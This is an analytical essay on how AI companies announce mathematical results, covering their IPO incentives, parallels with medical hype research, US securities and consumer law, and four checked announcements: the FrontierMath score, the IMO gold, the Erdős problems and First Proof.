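The medallists agree with two of the Declaration's other criticisms. They say companies often rush to announce solutions, without time to write them up properly or cite earlier work, and that this raises severe questions of attribution and plagiarism. Both criticisms are also relevant to hype, because a result looks newer than it is when readers can't see what it came from. Slower announcements with better references would address some of the concerns in both documents.

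Companies can also cause trouble by waiting to release results. In late October the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent group that OpenAI had consulted, urged the company to release a result whose formal verification OpenAI said was complete. In a statement that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, the group said that understanding should develop "in the open, with everyone given the same access". The main problem in both cases was evidently that the company controlled when other people could see the work, rather than how fast it acted.

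Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with much of the medallists' statement but was left "completely dissatisfied". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he writes that giant corporations obviously have commercial aims and don't share mathematicians' goals. He finds it naive to complain about this, especially after prominent mathematicians such as Tao had spent years encouraging colleagues to engage with AI. He also thinks universities share the blame because they judge researchers by their lists of publications. In his view, it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

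Doğan's second point also affects the argument about incentives. If universities also reward people for having many new and important results, academics have their own reasons to oversell their work.

Also in Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well." He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed many times, as mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation, computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb. He argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, so formally verified AI proofs would give them more to build on. If celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, he would regard that as a discovery rather than a loss.

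Nguyen compares this with navigation. Finding longitude was once a great scientific problem, but now anyone can do it with a satellite receiver, and nobody regrets the change. The comparison seems weak to me on the most important point, because a sailor needs to know where the ship is, not how the receiver works.

Mathematicians say they want the understanding itself. Nguyen's case is stronger if AI systems can also explain their proofs well. Gowers thinks they often do already and will probably get much better at it.

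Gowers declined to sign this statement too. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by looking at the gaps between them. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are always 6. He found that repeated subtraction also ends in a constant for higher powers. He didn't prove the theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when he met them again later in his education.

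The economist Joshua Gans had a similar thought when he read the medallists' statement. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, Gans (2026) recalls going to a library for one book and finding a more useful one beside it, an experience people lost when they began to search online.

Gowers disagrees with the medallists mainly about what mathematics is for. Some mathematicians mostly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others want understanding and work on problems to get it. He thinks the subject has benefited from having both, and fears that the medallists' wording implies that many mathematicians, himself included, have the wrong temperament. This disagreement is about values, so it gives a government no reason to think that AI is more or less capable than the medallists say.

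The Association for Human Mathematics, which launched in the same week as the medallists' statement, takes a harder line. It announced that it wanted to protect mathematics from "the jaws of AI companies" (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026). According to its *Members* page, people who join promise not to give commercial AI companies technical work, advice or publicity, and not to publish AI-generated mathematical texts. They can also promise not to use AI models in their research. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026) counted 1,008 members on 21 October, of whom 654 had made the optional promise.

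Like the Leiden Declaration, the Association for Human Mathematics says that the industry uses mathematics to advertise its products, but it goes further in doubting the worth of the results. In the association's *Statements* (2026), its communications group described the October release of more than 700 files as "a demonstration of power" and rejected OpenAI's claim that it advances the subject. Kontorovich had said that one proof in the same release deserved a Fields Medal. An official who consulted both him and the association would hear very different assessments, though the two might not disagree about whether the proof was correct.

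OpenAI has tried to calm the protests without giving up the research. In mid-October it pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation (Euronews, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation*, 2026). Two weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that AI was disrupting mathematics but said that the work must continue (Landymore, *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*, 2026). The money may help with the harm that the medallists describe, but it doesn't make announcements more accurate.

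### The disputed questions

Harris would say that part of this quarrel can't be settled by evidence. In Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*, he writes that the Declaration rests on ethical foundations, and that the vision of a mathematics without mathematicians is a political intervention. But governments can decide how far to trust companies' claims without first deciding what mathematics is for. That decision depends mainly on five questions:

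1. How much do AI companies gain from mathematical results, and do they exaggerate more than university researchers do?
2. How often do their announcements hold up on correctness, novelty, human help and importance?
3. Does success in mathematics show that an AI system will be good at other work?
4. Have governments acted on inflated claims, or do corrections reach them in time?
5. Which experts should governments consult, and how often are those experts right?

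## What AI companies gain from mathematical results, and what such incentives do to claims

Three leading American AI developers were preparing to sell shares to the public when Harris complained that laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment, and two of them have now sold shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June 2026, the day before the Leiden Declaration came out, that it had confidentially sent a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. SpaceX, the rocket company that had bought Elon Musk's AI laboratory xAI, had made its filing public twelve days earlier, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported OpenAI's filing on 8 June.

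SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, has not yet gone public. In late October, when Parekh (2026) wrote about its rivals' plans in *AI*, commentators expected OpenAI to list in 2027.

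A small change in investors' opinion is worth a lot when a company goes public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, lists about 801 million new shares at an expected price of $70 to $78, plus another 24 million from existing shareholders. The final price was $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). With that many new shares, each extra dollar on the price brought Anthropic about $800 million before fees, and the five dollars above the top of the range brought about $4 billion. Employees gained too, since they could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026).

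These prices depend mostly on what investors expect the companies to be able to do later. SpaceX hoped for a valuation of $1.75 trillion, about 94 times its 2025 revenue, after a year in which it lost $4.9 billion. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) concludes that the offering relied on expected growth rather than the existing business. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing. That commitment equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can afford it only if its models become much more useful, so it has good reason to convince people that they will.

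Harris's phrase "competition to the death" still seems too strong for Anthropic. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who closely read the relevant parts of the October filing, calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. With that much cash, Anthropic isn't going to fail next year because it lacks a mathematical result.

### Do investors pay for theorems?

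Nobody has shown how much of this money, if any, came from mathematics. Mowshowitz lists ten main points from Anthropic's filing, and none is about mathematics. He says that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company warns it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. OpenAI's draft is confidential, so outsiders can't check how the company presents its theorems to investors.

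Anthropic published mathematical results while its application was under way. In August it announced progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, and in September a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Both posts were fairly careful. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's model had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself and "didn't succeed". The September post explained that the checking was new but the mathematics was not. Some readers evidently overestimated the August result, because Scientific American ran a correction under the headline *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

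Two posts are a tiny sample, but they suggest looking for the influence of money in a company's choice of problem. Riemann and Fermat are probably the two most famous names a company could attach to a result in number theory. A company that chooses a famous problem can get most of the publicity it wants without exaggerating in the text. Mathematicians also care about famous problems, so the choice alone doesn't show that money was the motive.

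The timing of Anthropic's next result attracted more suspicion. On 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading, one of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis (AFP report in BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic researcher says Claude solved math’s greatest riddle*, 2026). In Caixin's *证明黎曼猜想，是一场踩中IPO节点的意外吗* (2026), the commentator Guo Ruidong asks whether the timing was a coincidence. Guo argues that proofs are becoming the most cost-effective publicity material for technology giants that want to keep up the story of AGI, because solving real-world problems is slow, expensive and uncertain.

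The proof was sound. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities around Lean and its library Mathlib verified it within days. The work took six weeks, according to The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (2026), so it overlapped with preparations for the IPO. By 20 November, Anthropic had already sold its shares at $83. If it had wanted the theorem to raise the offer price, it should have announced the result a week earlier. However, its lawyers might have objected to publishing such a claim before anyone had checked it, and a high share price is still useful after an IPO, when staff want to sell and the company may want to raise more money. On balance, I think the date is weak evidence of a sales tactic.

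Anthropic's share price is a rough test of whether the theorem impressed investors. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and fell to about $95 by the afternoon. Two trading days after the Riemann announcement, they fell as low as $76. *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) links the fall to a scandal around the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia and to doubts about spending on data centres. The shares recovered to as much as $107 on 30 November, when people expected the company to announce a discovery about encryption (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*). On 3 December they reached a record $123.18 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*).

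The share prices may mean that investors care little about the most famous theorem in the world but pay attention when mathematics might affect the security of banks. That fits the muted reaction of the financial journalists who saw no sign of AGI in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. But so much else happened in those two weeks that we can't tell from the prices. A proper test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies in the hours after each of many announcements.

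A company that expects a theorem to help its share price has an incentive to oversell the theorem, even if the company is wrong about what investors want. Reputation also influences which models customers choose and which employers researchers choose.

### Start-ups that sell checked proofs

Mathematics matters more directly to start-ups that work on little else, because a mathematical result demonstrates their product. Harmonic and Axiom Math both build systems that write proofs in Lean, and both tell investors that the same methods will one day guarantee that software is free of errors.

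Harmonic raised $100 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $875 million. Less than three weeks later, it announced that its system had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In November 2025 it raised another $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Its valuation rose by about two thirds after the announcement, but enthusiasm for AI companies was rising generally, and investors had already put in $100 million before the announcement.

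Axiom raised its first $64 million in the autumn of 2025, about two months before its system attracted attention by tackling the Putnam, a difficult competition for North American undergraduates. Its early investors were betting on the founders and a plan. When money comes before results, as it did here, a company faces a different kind of pressure, because it needs to produce results that justify the investment, preferably before it has to raise money again.

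### What the same pressures do in medicine

Medical researchers have studied exaggeration for decades, and two of their findings are useful here. Petroc Sumner of Cardiff University and his colleagues looked at university press releases for a study published in the BMJ in 2014. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, together with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories that followed. They then coded each text for three kinds of exaggeration, using the journal article as the standard:

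- 40% of the press releases gave readers more direct advice than the article did.
- 33% made a stronger claim about cause and effect, for example by turning "is associated with" into "causes".
- 36% of those about animal research drew a stronger conclusion about humans.

News stories mostly followed the press release. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. For exaggerated conclusions about humans, the figures were 86% and 10%. The study was observational, so it can't rule out that press officers and journalists independently exaggerate the same kinds of research. But the large gap supports the signatories' suspicion that exaggeration in the news often starts with the institution that did the research.

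Sumner and his colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage. In a later trial with 312 releases from British press offices, members of the same group found no sign that more cautious wording put journalists off. If this is also true of AI companies, some of their exaggeration gains them no extra coverage. Bratton and colleagues, also from the Cardiff group, compared releases from before and after the 2014 study became widely known. The share that overstated cause and effect fell from 28% to 13%, but the samples were small and there was no control group, so the 2014 study may not have been the reason.

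These universities had no shares to sell, yet they exaggerated in more than a third of cases, probably because academics and press officers also like attention. This complicates an argument that rests on commercial incentives. Showing that AI companies exaggerate more would require coding their announcements and those of mathematics departments in the same way, which nobody seems to have done. An official who trusted university press releases instead of company ones would not be much better protected from exaggeration.

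The method also needs a research article to compare the press release with, so it can't be used when a company publishes none. An article about a proof is a better standard than one about diet, since anyone with the training can check whether the proof is right. Sumner's coders would also have missed any exaggeration already in the article.

The best evidence about commercial funding in particular is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. The review covered 75 papers, each of which compared drug or device studies funded by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding. Manufacturer-funded studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding reported favourable results, about 64 of every 100 manufacturer-funded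 ones would.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment, so sloppy methods don't explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues suspect subtler choices, such as testing a new drug against a weak competitor or not publishing disappointing trials. They also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies did.

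Only part of this carries over to mathematics. Money can't make an invalid proof valid, and once Lean has verified a proof, a company can't tilt the result the way a drug company can by testing against a weak competitor. So the main finding about favourable results shouldn't worry anyone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. But AI companies choose which problems to try, and they can leave their failures unpublished just as drug companies can. The finding about conclusions is the most relevant, because a paper can contain a correct proof and still end with claims about general intelligence that the proof doesn't support.

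### Rivals and reputation

Companies also have reasons to be careful. Their competitors employ excellent mathematicians who are keen to find mistakes. When an OpenAI executive made an exaggerated claim about problems posed by Paul Erdős in October 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly called it embarrassing. Companies also want to hire mathematicians, and those with a choice of employers may avoid a company that their colleagues ridicule.

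Whether a company gains by exaggerating depends on how likely it is to be caught. Suppose a bolder claim would bring it 10 units of benefit, and exposure would lose it 50. The company comes out ahead on average if the chance of exposure is below one in five. Specialists usually catch false proofs and uncredited ideas, so a company would be foolish to bluff about correctness. They are much less likely to catch exaggerations about how little the staff helped or how much a theorem matters.

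Companies under commercial pressure can therefore be expected to announce correct proofs, exaggerate their novelty somewhat, and exaggerate most about autonomy, importance and general ability. The criticism of OpenAI's August results fits this prediction, since it discredited the sentence about a decade without progress but not the theorems.

### Securities and consumer law

American law also penalizes some exaggerations. The strictest rules cover the registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares. If the statement contains a falsehood that matters to investors, or misleads them by leaving out a fact, people who bought the shares can sue, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. The SEC's staff read these filings and ask questions, but the SEC doesn't vouch for them, as the standard notice on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)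 states.

SOC Investment Group challenged SpaceX over what its IPO filing left out about xAI, including whether the company had considered testing xAI's assets for a loss of value, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

The law also restricts how a company may promote its shares before selling them. When Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing in October, it gave little more than the type of share, the stock exchange and the names of two banks. Before the sale, a company can still publish factual news of the kind it regularly published before. Research results may therefore become more attractive as publicity, since they let a company appear in the newspapers without mentioning its shares.

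Blog posts, videos and interviews come under a broader rule, Rule 10b-5, which forbids materially misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of shares. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but here the accuser has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts also tend to excuse "puffery", vague praise that no sensible investor would rely on.

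In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC brought a case of this kind against Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. He had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases without human help. According to the prosecutors, workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand, and the rate of automation was effectively zero. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison. A mathematics company that hid a decisive human contribution while raising money would take a similar risk, though few cases would be as clear as Nate's.

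Consumer law applies even when a company isn't selling shares. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any company that misleads customers, and it expects advertisers to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. Also in April 2025, it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. An independent test on general writing found 53%, barely better than chance. The FTC said that Workado had developed the model for academic writing but sold it for all kinds of writing. Advertising a model's mathematics score as a measure of its general reasoning is the same mistake, and the Workado case shows that regulators can act on such claims when a company states a number.

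Like reputation, the law is best at punishing claims that somebody can test, such as the factual claim "Our model proved this without human help." It can do much less about "a historic step towards general intelligence", which is closer to puffery.

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 over a false mathematical claim would also have to show that it cost them money, usually because it kept the share price too high until the truth came out. Anthropic's shares fell after a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so investors would have some difficulty arguing that a false claim about a lesser theorem had raised the price.

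### Reasons to say too little

Companies sometimes gain by making their systems look less capable or less dangerous than they are, but the Leiden Declaration assumes in its recommendation on hype that they only exaggerate. Evidence of great capability can lead to regulation, oblige a company to adopt costly safeguards, or show competitors which methods are working. Customers and investors may also prefer a supplier that seems normal.

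Mowshowitz sees this last motive in Anthropic's filing. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like an ordinary business, and that it downplayed the danger of its technology "quite a lot". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns investors in the same filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both accounts can be accurate, since the filing includes the warning but, in Mowshowitz's view, gives it little space.

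Such a warning is poor evidence of whether the company believes it. In registration statements, companies list every risk their lawyers can think of, because investors who have read about a danger can't easily sue over it later. This is a more ordinary explanation than the common suspicion that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful.

A company may also want different readers to believe different things. For example, Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing centred on a plan to use AI to improve AI. Investors would welcome news that such a plan was working, but a regulator might respond by demanding safeguards that slow the work down.

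Suppose a company with such a plan has to tell a regulator how much AI already speeds up its research, and its honest estimates run from 20% to 60%. It has a reason to report 20%. An official who has learned only to discount companies' boasts would lower that figure further instead of raising it.

A document's intended reader is a better guide to how a company may distort its claims than general suspicion is. Advertisements and launch videos probably tend to overstate what a system can do, and reports to safety regulators probably tend to understate it. Mathematical announcements are usually more like advertisements. But a company could understate a result that weakened a widely used encryption method, because the company, its customers and the government might all prefer to keep the details quiet for a while.

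## Four announcements from 2024 to early 2026 and what checking found

Outsiders can check a company's claims about mathematics more easily than most of its other claims. Between December 2024 and February 2026, they examined four from OpenAI: a benchmark score, a result in a contest for school students, a batch of supposedly solved problems, and a set of research-level proofs. Google DeepMind attempted the same contest and the same research problems, so the two companies can be compared to some extent. Newer models have far surpassed all the models involved, but the four cases are still good evidence of how companies announce results and how long mistakes take to come out.

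### OpenAI's score on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced in a livestream that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, far more than any earlier model. The research group Epoch AI had launched this benchmark the month before. Its problems are unpublished and typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. The answers are mostly numbers or formulas, so a computer can mark them without anyone reading the model's reasoning.

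Hardly anyone could check the score at the time. OpenAI hadn't released o3, and Epoch AI kept the problems private so that models couldn't learn the answers from the internet. Readers had to trust the company and the test's independence, and OpenAI turned out to have paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which appeared a month later, explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was the sponsor.

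OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI also said that a separate set of problems would keep independent testing possible. But *bruce's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a message in which Epoch AI's lead mathematician said this set didn't exist yet.

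A company with access to the answers could train a model on them, which would make its score worthless. It could also try several versions of a model on the problems and announce whichever did best. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did either.

The most useful evidence comes from a much later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the main set, the model scored 52% on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. On Tier 4, a smaller set of especially hard problems, the scores were 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring about OpenAI's conduct in 2026, but they can't settle what happened with o3.

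OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own test on 18 April. The model solved around 10% of the problems, less than half the share OpenAI had announced. Crouse (2025) took the discrepancy as a reason to examine AI benchmarks closely in *OpenAI’s o3*.

Epoch AI suggested possible explanations without accusing OpenAI of anything. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes its statement that OpenAI might have used more computing time or more elaborate software around the model. Epoch AI also noted that OpenAI might have used an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while its own test used a later one with 290. The difference in versions probably can't explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems and a tenth of 290 is 29, so Epoch AI counted fewer correct answers in a larger collection. Unless the later version had dropped many of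 the older problems, the publicly released model must have done worse on problems that OpenAI's version had solved.

OpenAI's published results in December had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, but most people remembered the 25%. The higher figure may well have been accurate for a version of o3 that used a great deal of computing power. Of the five kinds of overstatement, this is closest to generality, because a score achieved under special conditions was a poor guide to what customers would get. The late disclosure of the funding doesn't fit any of the five. OpenAI could have described its score perfectly and still misled people who assumed the company had nothing to do with the exam.

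The correction took 17 weeks, mainly because outsiders had to wait for the model. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revised FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Both of o3's scores came from the version with the errors, so nobody knows precisely how well the model did.

FrontierMath scores have since risen sharply. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the Tier 4 record in autumn 2025 as 13%, set by GPT-5 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, solving 40 of its 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, a competitor that didn't fund the benchmark. An official who had decided in April 2025 that OpenAI's mathematical claims were mostly empty would have been badly wrong within a year and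 a half.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points. On 19 July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. According to his post, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked under the same rules as the students, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42.

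Google DeepMind announced its result for Gemini Deep Think on the Monday. The model had solved the same five problems as OpenAI's and received the same score. OpenAI had former IMO medallists grade its proofs, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records, whereas the IMO certified Google's result. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

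The choice of graders mattered more than in most exams. OpenAI's model scored 35 points, exactly the cut-off for a gold medal that year, so a stricter grader could have dropped it to silver by taking off a single point for a badly explained step. The IMO's graders follow a detailed marking scheme for each problem, which OpenAI's graders presumably didn't have.

OpenAI posted the proofs, so anyone with the training could read them, and nobody seems to have found a serious mistake. Google's official score on the same problems made OpenAI's score more believable. Later, outsiders got solutions to five of the six problems from GPT-5, a model anyone could use. They had some copies of it write proofs and others criticise the proofs, and then checked the results in Lean. That was an easier test, since people had already published solutions.

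Outsiders couldn't try the model, or check how much computing OpenAI had used and how many attempts it had made at each problem. Publicly available models were far weaker at the time. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that the best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31.55% on the same problems, which is about 13 points out of 42 and too few for any medal.

Most of the complaints about OpenAI concerned its timing. According to *Google Gemini, OpenAI Gold Medal in Math Olympiad, Advancing AI*, the IMO had asked the companies whose results it certified to publish them on 28 July, so that the students could enjoy their success first. OpenAI had not been part of that arrangement, and said that an IMO board member had given it permission to publish after the closing ceremony on the Saturday.

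The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that he had spoken to one organiser, who asked the company to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it did. An IMO coordinator disputed this in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, saying that OpenAI had announced its result before the ceremony and calling this "rude and inappropriate". Google didn't wait until 28 July either. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that the company had respected the IMO's original request to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause.

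If the coordinator is right, the early announcement was discourteous, but it didn't make the score false. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that OpenAI got publicity before Google for an equally good result. The two-day lead was evidently valuable, so companies in such a race have a reason to skip official checking even when they expect to pass it.

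OpenAI's claim was correct, and the company did not later retract it, but its importance was easy to misjudge. Of the 630 students who took part, 67 won gold medals, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Astonishing’: AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold Medals* (2025). So the Google and OpenAI models had matched some of the world's most talented teenagers on problems that people already knew how to solve, which is still far from research.

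Sam Altman emphasised that the system was a language model doing mathematics and had not been built as a specialised prover. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* interprets this as a sign that the company was well on its way to general intelligence. Even if Altman's description is accurate, that conclusion need not follow from it, so the journalist seems to have claimed more than the company's result supported.

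### Ten Erdős problems that people had already solved

Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in more than a thousand papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website because he found it hard to track which ones had been solved. By August 2025 he had listed nearly 1,000. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that he had changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" since the start of 2024, sometimes because somebody had found an old proof. Bloom uses "open" to mean that he doesn't know of a solution.

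In October 2025 researchers used GPT-5 to look for more of these forgotten proofs. Mark Sellke, a mathematician, wrote on X that it had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote in another post that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts. Sellke's post was true, but Weil's was false because he had replaced "listed as open" with "previously unsolved".

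This was the easiest of the four claims to check, because the solutions were in published papers that Bloom could look at. He replied on X that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found references he personally hadn't known about. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined Hassabis in criticising OpenAI publicly. Weil had deleted the post by 22 October, when Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, described it as a blunder from the previous weekend. Weil had overstated the novelty of the results, and the correction took a few days at most, as Gowers would expect.

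Part of this may be an honest misunderstanding, since "finding" a solution can mean either working it out or coming across it in a library. But The Decoder thinks Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, knew what GPT-5 had contributed and used the ambiguous phrase anyway. Whatever Weil believed, nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked Bloom before the post went out, although he could have answered in a few minutes.

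The researchers had asked GPT-5 to locate existing solutions, and it had done so. Some critics went too far in the other direction, including Olson, who wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which describes the work under the heading "Literature search", explains why it was useful. Bloom's numbering of the problems dates from 2024, so nobody can find an older paper by searching for a problem's number. Mathematicians usually have to follow long chains of references or guess which words an author in another field might have used, but with GPT-5 they could enter the problem statement itself. Terence Tao thought this kind of help was the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

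People without a company to promote have also made Weil's mistake. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had got GPT-5.2 to solve Erdős problem 333. A few hours later another user of Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős himself had published a solution in 1977. Barreto admitted that he had now made this mistake twice. Another supposedly open problem, number 397, had been a question in China's selection test for the 2012 Olympiad team.

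To see how common such cases were, a team led by Google DeepMind searched through 700 problems that Bloom had marked as open, and reported the results in January 2026. The team solved four of the problems and found old solutions to nine more, so about two thirds of the 13 solutions were old. Anyone who announces that an AI system has solved a problem from such a list should therefore expect the solution to be old until a thorough search suggests otherwise.

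A newer benchmark reduces this risk by having a specialist choose the problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and requires a proof or disproof of each in Lean. Five AI systems each had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, solved two (3%). As far as Bloom knows, both would be new results. The paper also reports the 66 problems that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve, whereas companies' announcements usually omit failures.

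### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer and Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, designed First Proof to avoid both the secrecy of FrontierMath and the confusion over old solutions. On 5 February 2026 they published ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers, each in about five pages or less, but had not posted the proofs anywhere. They uploaded their solutions in encrypted form and released the key on the night of 13 February, which gave companies and amateurs about a week to try the questions.

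In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) state that they took no funding for the project and that none of them worked for an AI company during it. They also caution that ten questions without a grading scheme are not a benchmark. Under their rules, a system could not rely on people for any mathematical idea. The organisers tried the publicly available models and got correct proofs of only two questions, the ninth and tenth.

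OpenAI posted attempts at all ten questions at midnight Pacific time, just after the deadline. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on social media that six of them had "a high chance of being correct". Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that mathematicians were already pointing to possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI revised its estimate on 20 February. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five attempts the company considers likely to be correct, on questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, and says it now believes its answer to question 2 is wrong. OpenAI credits the organisers' commentary and further community analysis for the change.

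A wrong proof at this level can look very convincing. Paul Nelson of Aarhus University asked in question 2 whether a single mathematical object would work for every member of a large family. In the organisers' tests, models sometimes built a different object for each member, a much easier task with a well-known solution. It is like being asked for a master key and proving that every door has a key. Lauren Williams of Harvard saw a similar problem on question 3. She had asked for a random process that produced certain probabilities without using the formula for them in its rules. The models gave a standard recipe that relies on that formula.

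OpenAI's first estimate was reasonable. If each of six proofs has an 85% chance of being correct, then on average about five will be correct, and the chance that all six are is less than 40%. One incorrect proof is therefore roughly what OpenAI should have expected. The company also admitted the error within a week and named the question, so this was at most a very mild overstatement of correctness.

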